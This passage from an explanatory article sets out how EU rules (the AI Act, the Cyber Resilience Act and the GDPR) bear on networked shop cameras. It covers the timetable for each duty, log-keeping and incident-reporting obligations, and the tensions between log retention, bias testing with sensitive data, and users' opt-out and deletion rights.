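To save bandwidth, the company has its shop cameras send one-minute summaries without pictures. But a summary from 6 a.m., when only the cleaner is in the shop, still describes one person.

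### What EU law requires

Two EU laws are directly relevant to these devices. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of most products that contain software and can connect to a network. Medical devices and cars have their own security rules and fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) |
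| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's template for monitoring plans (AI Act) |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recognising people by their faces at a distance (AI Act) |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining security requirements for products (Cyber Resilience Act) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices (AI Act) |

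The European Union set the present AI Act dates in July 2026 by postponing duties that would have begun in August. High-risk systems already on the market by these dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A camera that recognised shoppers' faces or judged their emotions would be high-risk, but one that only counts people probably is not.

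A high-risk system must keep logs automatically. The deployer, the act's term for the company that uses the system, must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The provider, which developed the system, must keep its own logs for the same minimum period, under the text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. This duty, reproduced in SpringLex's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), amounts to a legal requirement for telemetry.

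The reporting duties in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) already apply, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms, and they cover products sold before the act's other rules take effect. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it must send a first warning within 24 hours and details within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the detailed one. The manufacturer must also tell the affected users.

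From December 2027, a new product must record relevant internal activity, such as access to its data or changes to its functions, "with an opt-out mechanism for the user". It must process only the data its purpose requires, personal or not, and let users permanently delete their data and settings. It must also protect against changes "not authorised by the user". Under that wording, the user decides what counts as tampering, which is closer to Stallman's view than to Google's, but manufacturers do not have to let owners install other software.

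### Where the duties pull apart

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Article 26 of the AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law, so the GDPR can require earlier deletion. The German blog datenschutz notizen nevertheless calls the six months a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to keep data.

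Deciding what to log is harder. A face-recognition camera could keep the time, the model's hash and the confidence score for six months and delete the pictures after a few days. That would be enough for most monitoring. But if a shopper complained in the second month that the camera had mistaken her for a thief, the company would no longer have the picture that could settle her complaint.

To find out whether the detector misses wheelchair users, the company has to collect pictures of them. These probably count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The July 2026 amendments allow providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct certain biases, if no other data will do. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Outside high-risk systems, the bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or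 fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, so an inaccurate visitor count may not qualify.

The opt-out in the Cyber Resilience Act creates a similar problem. If the franchisee switches off activity recording, the company loses the records it would need to investigate a break-in and write its final report. An intruder would also want to switch it off, so the company could include the setting in the camera's measured configuration, which lets the verifier detect changes, and require someone to press a button on the camera to change it. Deletion raises the same problem for any high-risk system that keeps its logs only on the device, because an owner who wipes the device before selling it destroys records that the deployer has to keep.

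These rules may change again. The Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, which generally requires consent before a company reads data from someone's phone. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the changes.

The camera's user, presumably the franchisee or the company, can opt out. A shopper has rights under the GDPR, such as asking what personal data the company holds about her. But she cannot opt out on the camera itself, so in practice her surest way to refuse is to shop somewhere else.
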